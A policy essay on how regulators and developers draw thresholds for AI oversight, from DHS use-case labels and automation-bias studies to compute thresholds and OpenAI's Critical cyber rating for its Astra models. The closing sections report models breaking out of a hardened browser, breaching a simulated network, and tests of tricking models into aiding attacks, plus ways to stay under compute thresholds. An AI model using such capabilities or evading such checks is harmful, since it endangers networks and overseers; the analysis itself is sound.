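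Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the VA had described its protections for veterans in more detail in 2024. She said the VA might be taking the same care but publishing less about it. Outsiders cannot tell how much care an agency takes from a form, whether the agency leaves it blank or ticks every box. They would need the test results, or at least the impact assessment.

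#### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify, a phone app for identifying people in the field, shows what can happen when an agency accepts the high-impact label. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use it to photograph a person's face or identity document, or to capture fingerprints without contact. The app sends the data to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which, like ICE, is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). CBP's systems search government records and return possible matches with biographical details. *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (Bloomberg News, 2026) reports that officers have used the app on suspected undocumented immigrants and on American protesters.

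A false match could lead officers to detain the wrong person. ICE reported in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* that the app had been in operation since May 20, 2025. As of January 2026, about eight months later, ICE still described every safeguard as in progress, including the testing meant to happen before deployment. ICE had not yet identified the app's potential impacts because it planned to do so in the impact assessment, which was unfinished. It also had no appeal process for people who wanted to contest a match.

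OMB's policy allowed ICE to use Mobile Fortify without all the required safeguards until April 3. After that, ICE had to have them in place, obtain waivers or stop using the app. FedScoop reported after the deadline that DHS was still using it and had not updated its public inventory. ICE may have finished the work without publishing it. If not, it was ignoring the rule rather than avoiding it by relabelling, because the app was openly classified as high-impact. An agency has little need to relabel a system to avoid safeguards if nobody enforces the deadline.

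### Homeland Security's July revision

DHS finally posted an updated inventory in July 2026. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS generally filled in the safeguard sections for its high-impact uses but also changed several labels and stages.

CBP downgraded a tool that lets travelers verify their identity on a mobile device. It gave no reason and erased the safeguard information it had published. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said that CBP had done the work and then "deleted the evidence of it." OMB's form does not require safeguard information for a use below the high-impact threshold, so the deletion is less suspicious than it sounds. The missing reason is a bigger problem, because a traveler whom the tool fails to recognize cannot learn why CBP no longer considers it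 high-impact.

DHS did explain why it downgraded a visa database that uses facial recognition to detect fraud. It described the tool as an advanced search function whose output is not a principal basis for any decision. DHS also raised a Transportation Security Administration screening tool to high-impact and reported on its safeguards, but marked an appeal process as not applicable. Bowman objected that the tool could contribute to someone losing the freedom to travel.

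ICE also changed the stage it listed for some uses. It had listed a license plate reader as operational since September 2025 but moved it back to pilot status in July, again without giving a reason. It also deleted the reader's safeguard fields, all of which had read "in progress." ICE moved a translation tool for immigration interviews from development to deployment, with a start date of June 2025. The tool had therefore been in use for about a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed.

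DHS retired some high-impact tools. One was ICE's "Hurricane Score," which had been used since 2019 to rate people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. Another screened the résumés of ICE job applicants and had been in use only since January. If ICE has stopped using them, retiring these tools ended the risks they posed as well as the paperwork they required.

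*DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. The late update and unexplained downgrades support that judgment, although DHS did more in July than agencies that never revisited their lists.

### How much of this was gaming?

*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) makes the most direct accusation of gaming. Froude, a research analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, argues that DHS uses the words "principal basis" as a loophole to keep immigration enforcement tools below the threshold. In January, DHS had 51 active high-impact uses and another 46 that it had presumed to be high-impact but decided were not, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland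 Security* (2026). DHS ruled out most of the 46 because, it said, the AI only supported a decision.

Froude's best example is a system of surveillance towers on the border. The towers detect people, vehicles and animals, identify which are likely to be people, and alert border agents. DHS determined that the system was not high-impact, reasoning that the AI only signals when something it can recognize comes into view. Froude replies that the agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so an alert determines where they go. This argument is strong for the decision to send agents, when the alert may be the only information anyone has, but weaker for an arrest, when the agents can see whom they have found.

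There is a similar dispute over ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts information from records such as warrants. DHS says the tool's output is limited to standardized addresses, but Froude cites reporting that ICE uses it to map potential deportation targets in an area. If officers use that map to choose a neighborhood, the addresses matter much more than DHS's description suggests.

Froude goes too far in claiming that DHS has declined to classify its immigration enforcement tools as high-impact. Mobile Fortify has that label, and the Hurricane Score had it. If DHS had wanted to hide its most controversial tools, it would have started with those. DHS also published its reason for not classifying the towers as high-impact, which let Froude criticize that reason. DHS appears more likely to have interpreted a vague phrase in its own favour than to have disguised a system, but such an interpretation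 can leave people just as exposed.

Confusion explains some of the variation between agencies better than deliberate avoidance does. Energy set up a working group and a checklist to identify high-impact AI, and Labor uses an assessment form. The Department of Transportation has a special committee and a tracking system, yet it flagged none of its 66 AI uses in 2024. Officials who follow such different procedures will probably classify similar software differently.

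Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that HHS's explanations were only two sentences long, too short to show whether its reading was faithful or opportunistic. The explanations for most of the downgrades also leave this unclear. The narrower 2025 list probably explains more of them than gaming does, because so many agencies gave a reason that matches the change in wording, though an official who wanted to avoid the work would give the same reason.

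ICE's license plate reader is the most suspicious case, because neither the new wording nor earlier overcaution explains why a tool that had been in operation for months would become a pilot. ICE could answer the suspicion with the pilot certificate that OMB requires, dated before the July update, and with records showing that fewer officers used the reader afterwards, since unchanged use would mean that ICE had changed only the paperwork.

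## The shared test: how far a person relies on the output

Medical device law and federal AI policy both ease or remove requirements on a system when a person, rather than the software, actually makes the decision. A threshold that depends on who decides is a reliance test. The test is reasonable because a wrong recommendation does no harm if someone rejects it. But someone usually has to classify the system before anyone knows how carefully people will check its output.

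### Three wordings of one idea

FDA's 1987 draft policy, the 2016 act and OMB's two AI policies word this test differently, and the wording affects what evidence could prove that a system belongs below the threshold.

| Wording | What decides the result | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| An opportunity for "competent human intervention" (FDA, 1987) | Whether a qualified person has a chance to stop or change the result | The product's design, and the time between its output and any effect on the patient |
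| Independent review, so that the professional does not rely "primarily" on the output (Congress, 2016) | What the maker intends the professional to do | Labels, advertising, the explanation on the screen, tests with users |
| Output that serves as "a principal basis" for a decision (OMB, 2024 and 2025) | What actually justifies the decision | Case files, software logs, and decisions made with and without the output |

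Suppose a program ranks blood pressure drugs for a patient and links each one to a treatment guideline. Under the 1987 wording, the program is exempt because the doctor can choose a different drug. Under the 2016 wording, it is probably excluded too because its maker designed it so that the doctor can check the ranking. But if doctors in a federal clinic always prescribe the top-ranked drug without opening the guideline, the ranking is a principal basis for the treatment, and the clinic's use of the program is high-impact.

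The 1987 wording is the easiest to apply, since an inspector can see from the design whether anyone has a chance to intervene, but the inspector learns the least about what people do with that chance. For the 2016 wording, FDA suggests that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether professionals can review the basis for a recommendation. Such a test can show that doctors understand the explanation when asked to read it, but not that they will read it at the end of a night shift.

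OMB's wording is the closest to the actual risk, because harm depends on what people do with an output. It is also the hardest to apply in advance, because the best evidence is a record of real decisions, which doesn't exist until the agency has used the system for a while.

Relying "primarily" on something implies that there is one main source, but a decision can have more than one principal basis. If a parole board based a refusal equally on a risk score and a psychologist's report, each would be "a principal basis" for it. Agencies that dropped the high-impact label because the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision were applying a narrower test than OMB wrote.

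### The August 2026 hiring memo

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) gives the most detailed official reading of "principal basis." Scott Kupor directs OPM, the agency that oversees federal hiring. The memo gives OPM's views, developed in consultation with OMB, whose policy prevails if the two conflict. OPM is also an interested party, because it wants agencies to cut their average hiring time to 80 days and is adding AI features to the hiring software it provides to them.

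Kupor calls the inquiry "functional, not formal". The classification depends on whether the documented record shows that an official's own judgment supplied the justification for the decision. The official's signature or a claim that somebody reviewed the output does not keep a use below the threshold.

This principle is demanding, but OPM draws fairly relaxed conclusions from it. OPM considers résumé screening typically not high-impact if an official reviews the underlying record. It takes the same view of software that recommends which applicants to reject, and even of software that scores and ranks candidates, if the agency meets further conditions.

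In the memo, OPM treats résumé screening as presumed high-impact because of its subject, and only then considers whether the output is a principal basis for a decision. An agency that wants to avoid the high-impact label must therefore document the facts and notify its chief AI officer. This resolves a doubt, at least for hiring, about OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, since an agency reading the list literally could skip the written determination.

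#### Screening résumés under OPM's conditions

A hypothetical agency receives 400 applications for an accounting job that requires 24 college credits in accounting. Its software finds each applicant's transcript, adds up the relevant credits and writes a short summary. According to one summary, the applicant has 18 credits and does not qualify.

The table lists OPM's main conditions for keeping this use below the threshold, with records that could support each one.

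| Condition | Record that would support it |
|---|---|
| The output identifies the documents behind each finding | A link from the summary to the right page of the transcript |
| An official reviews the whole application, including but not limited to the summary | Logs showing which documents the official opened before deciding |
| The official justifies the decision from those documents | A written reason that names the courses, in words the software did not supply |
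| The official would reach the same result from the documents alone | Decisions on a sample of applications by a second official who has not seen the summaries |
| The agency checks accuracy by sampling, with particular attention to rejections | Error rates, with a separate figure for rejected applicants |

OPM does not require the logs or the second official, but without something like them an agency would struggle to show that it met the conditions, because a careless reviewer can sign off just as a careful one does. If the official agrees with the software on 398 of the 400 applications, the software may be almost always right, or the official may not be reading the transcripts.

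The agency could test how far the official relies on the software by, for example, putting 20 false summaries into a practice batch and counting how many the official corrects. An official who catches 18 is judging independently, while one who catches three is mostly approving what the software wrote. In the second case, by OPM's own reasoning, the agency should treat the use as high-impact.

#### Does the review leave any time saved?

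Suppose a full application takes ten minutes to read and a summary takes two. Without the software, the official needs about 67 hours for 400 applications. An official who read only the summaries would finish in about 13 hours, and agencies buy such tools for that kind of saving. But OPM's conditions require a review of the whole application, so most of that saving disappears.

As a compromise, the official could read in full only the applications that the software marks as unqualified. If it marks 300 of the 400, the official needs 53 hours, which saves a fifth of the time. This would still not satisfy OPM's conditions for the other 100, and it would miss people whom the software wrongly marks as qualified, though a later interview might catch them.

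The software can still save some time without replacing the official's review. If it takes the official to the right page of each transcript, a full review might take seven minutes instead of ten, for a total of about 47 hours. An agency that reports much larger savings should explain how its officials are still reviewing the record. Time saved is useful evidence about reliance, and agencies probably collect it anyway to justify the purchase.

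#### Scores and rankings

Scoring is harder to review than counting credits. OPM's conditions require each score to be traceable to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers. An official must be able to review how the software derived the score, though a summary is enough. The official must also confirm that the score is correct under the plan.

An official can easily check the software's score when the scoring plan gives two points for each year of experience, because the check is simple arithmetic. Checking is harder when the plan gives up to five points for an essay about leadership. If the software awards three points and highlights the sentences it counted, the official can confirm the score only by grading the essay again. A quick look at the highlighted sentences would show that the score has some basis, but not that it is correct.

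Rankings add another difficulty because an applicant's place depends on everyone else's score. An official who carefully checks only the top ten candidates cannot tell whether the person in eleventh place should have been third.

OPM still keeps the least reviewable tools above the threshold. An agency should treat a use as high-impact if nobody can trace a score to the plan, or if the AI is the only scorer and gives the official no reviewable basis for certifying the result. Whatever the label, agencies must verify, among other duties, that AI-assisted steps apply veterans' preference correctly and meet accessibility rules, and that rejected applicants can still ask for reconsideration. If a use is not classified as high-impact, the agency avoids OMB's package of impact assessment, independent review and monitoring.

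### Do people catch the software's mistakes?

Whether these conditions protect anyone depends on how well people review a machine's output. According to the FDA, automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt.

Radiologists reading mammograms are well placed to catch wrong advice because they can see the evidence themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even the very experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

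The run of correct suggestions at the start may have encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest. This makes the experiment more realistic, since hospital staff would have the same experience with any tool that is usually right. The 30% error rate is less realistic, because few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong that often. Rarer errors might be even harder to catch, because a reviewer who almost never finds one has less reason to keep looking.

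Language models can mislead doctors in a similar way. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the other half, whose advice had no errors. Some of this gap may reflect the lack of good advice on those three cases, which the study could not separate from the effect of bad advice because it had no group working without AI. Still, the training did not enable the doctors to disregard the bad advice and score as well as the others.

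The evidence from government is more encouraging. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group all civil servants. Participants made hypothetical decisions after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. This suggests that people do not defer to machines more than to experts, but they could still have trusted both too much. The civil servants also took part soon after a Dutch scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually wary.

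*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined real decisions and found that human review worked. At a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff saw a risk score before deciding whether to investigate a report. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family, so they could notice when a score did not fit. Clinicians in Medicare's Texas pilot also often overruled the AI.

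People can catch a machine's mistakes, but the results vary too much for a regulator to assume they will. Independent information seems to help, although the radiologists had the image and still made mistakes. An agency would describe the workflows in the hotline and the mammogram experiment in much the same way, saying that a trained person sees the output, considers the evidence and makes the final decision.

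### When an exemption assumes that review works

A reliance test can exempt the systems whose outputs people check least. An agency that says a person reviews a tool's output may avoid the duties to test the tool, train its operators and monitor the results. Those duties would have shown whether the review works.

Suppose two offices use the same screening software, which makes 50 mistakes in every 1,000 applications, and officials in both offices catch one mistake in five. The first office accepts the high-impact label, finds through testing that the software misreads foreign transcripts, and makes a correction that removes 30 of the mistakes. Officials catch four of the remaining 20, so 16 applicants get a wrong result. The second office avoids the label because its officials review every application. They catch ten of the 50 mistakes, so 40 applicants get a wrong result.

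Both offices have equally weak reviewers. The second does worse because its classification treated the review as a reason not to test the software.

OPM has anticipated part of this problem. Its model form for a determination commits the agency to reconsider if testing or audits show that the review is not working as documented. Kupor also requires officials to treat a use as high-impact if in practice they approve outputs without looking at the record. These safeguards depend on someone measuring the review after deployment, and an agency has little reason to look hard for evidence that would end its own exemption.

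### One program in a veterans' hospital

A single program can be below FDA's threshold and above OMB's. For example, a company might sell a Veterans Affairs hospital a program that identifies patients likely to fall at home in the coming year. The program uses each patient's age, diagnoses, prescriptions and past fractures from the medical record. The doctor sees a list of options, such as physiotherapy, a medication review or a bone scan, with the guideline behind each option and a summary of the company's validation study.

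FDA would probably consider this program non-device decision support. It does not analyze images or streams of measurements, it uses ordinary medical information, and it gives a professional several options with enough time and explanation to check them. It resembles one of FDA's examples, a program that uses a patient's age, sex and radiology report to suggest follow-up for low bone density. If the program displayed an 18% risk of falling instead of a list of options, it would probably be a device, but one that FDA does not intend to enforce its rules against. FDA would not review either version before sale.

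OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes patient risk assessment. The hospital must therefore consider whether the output is a principal basis for decisions about patients, which depends on how its staff use the program.

In one arrangement, a doctor sees the list during an appointment, after talking to the patient and watching them walk. The doctor has independent evidence and might have ordered physiotherapy anyway. An official could reasonably determine that this use is not high-impact, and would have to document that decision in writing.

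In another arrangement, the hospital runs the same program overnight on all 10,000 of its older patients, and a nurse calls the 500 it flags. Suppose that 600 of the 10,000 will fall in the coming year and that the program flags 300 of them. The nurse reviews each flagged record and may notice that some of the other 200 flagged patients are in no danger. But nobody reviews the 9,500 unflagged patients, 300 of whom will fall, so the hospital relies entirely on the program when it doesn't call them.

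The second use is high-impact even though a professional reviews every output the program displays. Reviewing flagged cases can correct false alarms, but it cannot find the patients the program missed. To find them, the hospital would have to check a sample of unflagged records or compare the program's results with later falls. Testing and monitoring under OMB's minimum practices could include both.

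FDA's exclusion of the program would be poor evidence for the hospital's determination. FDA excluded it because its maker intends doctors to review the basis for the advice, but OMB's test depends on what the hospital's staff do, which the maker may not know. A hospital that cited the exclusion as proof that its staff review the advice carefully would be relying on an untested assumption that doctors use the program as its maker intends.

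### California and Colorado draw the same line in different places

Two states are about to apply reliance tests to private companies, and their rules differ on how much human review counts. Both sets of rules are due to take effect on January 1, 2027, though a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI could delay Colorado's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). New York City's hiring law and an exemption in the EU's AI Act also depend on how much an output influences a decision.

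California's privacy rules cover software that "substantially" replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and employment. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that software does this when a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Software reviewed this way is outside the rules.

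Colorado starts from a much broader definition. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to technology that companies use to "make, guide, or assist" decisions about individuals, but only if the output materially influences a consequential decision. To meet that test, the output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or recommending a result. Trivial and clerical uses do not count.

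The state attorney general's office has been writing rules to clarify that test. Its August draft offered a lower and a higher standard for what counts as more than a minimal factor (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*). The October draft chose one and kept an earlier presumption that an output influenced a decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. A company can rebut this presumption with evidence from the time of the decision, such as a record that someone independently reviewed substantial information.

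The table applies both sets of rules to an invented lender that is large enough for California's to cover.

| How the lender refuses a loan | California | Colorado, under the October draft |
|---|---|---|
| The software refuses it and nobody looks at the file | Covered | Covered |
| An officer sees the software's recommendation and signs without reading the file | Covered | Presumed covered, with little evidence to rebut it |
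| An officer studies the file and agrees with the recommendation | Not covered | Presumed covered, but the lender can rebut it |
| The software only puts the applicant's documents in order | Not covered | Not covered |

The dispute is over the third case. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects that Colorado's presumption confuses correlation with causation. Writing on its behalf, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that a trained reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the software. The more accurate the software is, the more often a careful reviewer will agree with it, so the presumption would apply most often to the most accurate tools. Crenshaw adds that the presumption weakens a company's incentive to have people review decisions at all.

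It is true that agreement does not prove influence, just as 398 matching decisions would not prove that a federal hiring official had stopped reading. But the presumption only decides who has to produce the evidence. Putting that burden on the lender is sensible because the lender has the logs and the officer's notes, while a refused applicant has only a letter. The lender can meet the burden by keeping the records that a real review would create anyway.

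The Chamber wants Colorado to drop the presumption and consider instead whether the decision-maker understands the subject, independently reviews relevant information, and can reject the output. This would bring Colorado close to California's test. In 1987, FDA also looked for the ability to reject an output, but that ability is weak evidence that anyone uses it. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organizations asked for stronger rules at the attorney general's office's hearing on October 26.

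Colorado's best idea is to make human review a duty rather than grounds for an exemption. After an adverse outcome, a person can request reconsideration by a trained reviewer who considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". The company must provide this review only as far as is commercially reasonable, but a lender can't gain an exemption by promising it in advance.

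The law excludes tools that only summarize or organize information for human review, so a company might try to avoid the law by describing a recommendation as a summary. The legislature partly blocked this by denying one of the exclusions to systems that produce a score, ranking, classification or similar inference that materially influences the decision. A private employer's summary stating that an applicant "does not qualify" would therefore probably be covered, although OPM considers much the same output typically not high-impact when an official reviews the record.

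The law largely exempts health care. Most of its duties do not apply to medical devices overseen by the FDA, or to Colorado health care providers covered by the federal health privacy law, except in employment decisions. A private hospital in Denver could run the falls program overnight and owe its patients little under this law beyond a general notice that it uses advanced technologies.

### Should reliance decide who gets oversight?

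There is a good argument for reliance tests. A tool whose output a skeptical expert actually checks is less dangerous than the same tool acting alone, and regulators have limited time. If careful review brought no benefit under the rules, some organizations might stop paying for it. The tests also spare agencies from writing an impact assessment for every search tool an official uses on a case.

This argument depends on evidence that the review happens, which agencies usually lack when they classify a system. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings, who analyzed the federal inventory, told FedScoop that "principal basis" is an extremely narrow definition. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the 2024 policy, said that high-impact AI often informs a person as part of a larger process, which makes it hard to tell whether the output is a principal basis. She suggested asking only whether the AI is part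 of the decision-making process, which she called "a much easier line to determine".

OMB's own account of the risks supports her. In 2024, OMB wrote about the dangers of relying on AI "to inform or carry out" agency decisions. In its 2025 policy, it likewise recognized that risks can arise when AI only informs a decision, and when the people involved do not know how much it influenced them. Yet that policy's threshold excludes AI that informs a decision without being a principal basis for it.

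Friedler's test would cover more systems, though the increase might be manageable. Adding the 110 uses that agencies presumed high-impact in 2025 and then ruled out would lengthen the high-impact list by about a quarter. The true increase would be larger, because some agencies never identified their supporting tools as presumed high-impact. The rule could still require a significant effect on someone's rights or safety, which would exclude software that schedules an agency's meetings.

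With that limit, participation in the decision is the better threshold. An outsider can check it from a description of the workflow, without guessing what an official was thinking. Reliance could then affect how much assurance a system needs. An agency could reasonably do less of the other testing if it had planted errors and found that its officials caught nearly all of them, but not if it only asserted that they reviewed carefully.

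Under Friedler's test, an agency could still dispute what counts as the decision. It might say that a fraud score only helps choose which files to open, and that the decision comes later, when an investigator stops a payment. The rule would need to count such early choices as decisions when they determine who is investigated or who never gets a call from a nurse.

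## Thresholds for frontier models: computing power and capability

A reliance test examines a particular decision, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list the decisions the model will affect. Some dangers also come from the model's own capabilities. If a model can break into a well-defended network, anyone who gets around its safeguards or steals a copy can use it to do so.

Some rules therefore classify the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, before it is clear how people will use them. Legislators have mostly set thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model, while developers' own safety policies base them on what the model can do.

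### The lines in Europe, California and New York

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Ten thousand chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would take about 29 days to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. They would take about 290 days to reach 10^26, the threshold in California and New York.

| Law | Training compute | Further condition | Main duties |
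|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | None, but the developer can contest the result | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | Publish a safety framework; smaller developers owe only transparency and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | Similar to California's, plus registration with the state |

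A model that crosses the European threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, meaning harm on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no such risk, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as test results and the number of users.

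This procedure is stricter than OMB's for uses presumed to be high-impact, because an AI developer in Europe has to persuade the regulator that the presumption shouldn't apply, while a federal agency decides that for its own uses.

California's law has been in effect since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 identified large developers by their spending on training compute. The amended law instead uses annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A start-up that has raised $5 billion but sold nothing would therefore not have to register or publish a safety framework, however powerful its model. It would still have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

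Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company subject to the fuller duties, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Illinois's frontier law takes effect in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so none resembles FDA approval.

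### Estimating which side a model is on

A standard formula gives a rough figure for training compute:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

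Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that is now old but convenient for this purpose. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The model's training compute is almost four times the European threshold but well under the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

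The formula needs more care with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from later in 2024. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process any one token. The smaller number is the correct one to use because the idle parameters take almost no computing. With 14.8 trillion tokens, it gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10^24, about a third of the European threshold. Using the total number of parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

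### Where the number misleads

DeepSeek reported that its model beat Meta's on most of the benchmarks it ran. By these estimates, DeepSeek's model used less than a tenth of the training compute, yet the European presumption covers only Meta's. Developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation, so increasingly capable models can be trained below a fixed threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, after 27 months a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using a tenth of the computing.

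Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does after release. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 10^14 operations to write a 500-token answer. If a customer lets it write a million tokens of reasoning and failed attempts before answering, it uses 2,000 times as many. The model may then solve problems that it could not solve in 500 tokens, but its training compute is the same.

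A developer can also train a small model on text written by a large one. For example, a model with 50 billion parameters might learn from 10 trillion tokens, two trillion of them written by a model with a trillion active parameters. Training the small model takes 3 × 10^24 operations, and writing the text takes another 4 × 10^24. The EU counts both, but the total of 7 × 10^24 is still below its threshold. That total excludes the operations used to train the large model, although the small model may have acquired some of the large one's abilities.

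Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, is a problem for compute thresholds because it can take so little compute. A company might use 10^22 operations to teach Meta's model to hack, about 0.03% of the original training. California counts fine-tuning toward a model's total, but such a small addition would rarely push a model over the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it only if the changes use more than a third of the original compute.

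### Why keep such a crude number?

Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, so a compute threshold can impose duties while there is still time to prepare. A capability test needs a model that is at least partly trained. An inspector can also check the compute figure against the number of chips, how long they ran and the electricity bill, without judging anyone's intentions, so it is much harder to dispute than a term like "principal basis".

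A developer that avoids a computing-power threshold by stopping training just below it usually gives up some performance, whereas a medical software company loses almost nothing by changing a label. Distillation, which means training a model on a larger model's outputs, is the main way to avoid the threshold without that loss. Regulators could reduce this by asking developers which model generated their training text.

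A computing-power threshold is a good way to decide which developers must test their models, but a poor measure of danger. The European design suits this use best because the Commission can add dangerous models that fall below the threshold and exempt models above it that are not dangerous. California and New York have no comparable way to cover a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations without changing the definition in their laws. The case for the threshold would be much weaker if a regulator treated every model below it as safe.

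### Thresholds that developers write and apply

Developers' safety frameworks tie safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, has "High" and "Critical" levels for several dangers. As OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them.
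- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

OpenAI's capability threshold reflects danger more directly than a count of operations does, but it leaves a good deal to judgment. OpenAI has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" target must be. It also writes the definition, runs or commissions the tests, interprets the results and decides whether its safeguards are good enough for release.

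On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its Astra model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and monitored the model's reasoning during training and testing. Acting before it was certain made sense because waiting for proof would have left the model under weaker controls while the tests continued.

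By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it made a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On the new test, Astra did far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

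OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to selected testers. It judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards might block the requests Astra didn't refuse, but the framework lets OpenAI decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

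The Critical rating counts in OpenAI's favor, because it delayed parts of Astra's development and brought extra restrictions. A company that wanted to game its own framework would have rated the model High instead. The Critical rating had some commercial benefit, since it also advertised a powerful product to security teams, but the restrictions and delays probably outweighed that benefit.

### What outside tests add

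The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra's ability to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. According to its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones. These results show a large improvement but don't settle whether Astra reaches the Critical level. The Elite failures could count against that classification if it required success against the best-protected systems, but OpenAI's definition requires it only against "many hardened" ones.

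The UK government's AI Security Institute produced stronger evidence in December. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The institute spent five months building it with a security firm, and the country's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

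| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute said the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The results fit the second condition well because the models had to find their own route through a hardened network. They also match the lower rating OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 Sol. A compute threshold would probably have put all three models in the same category.

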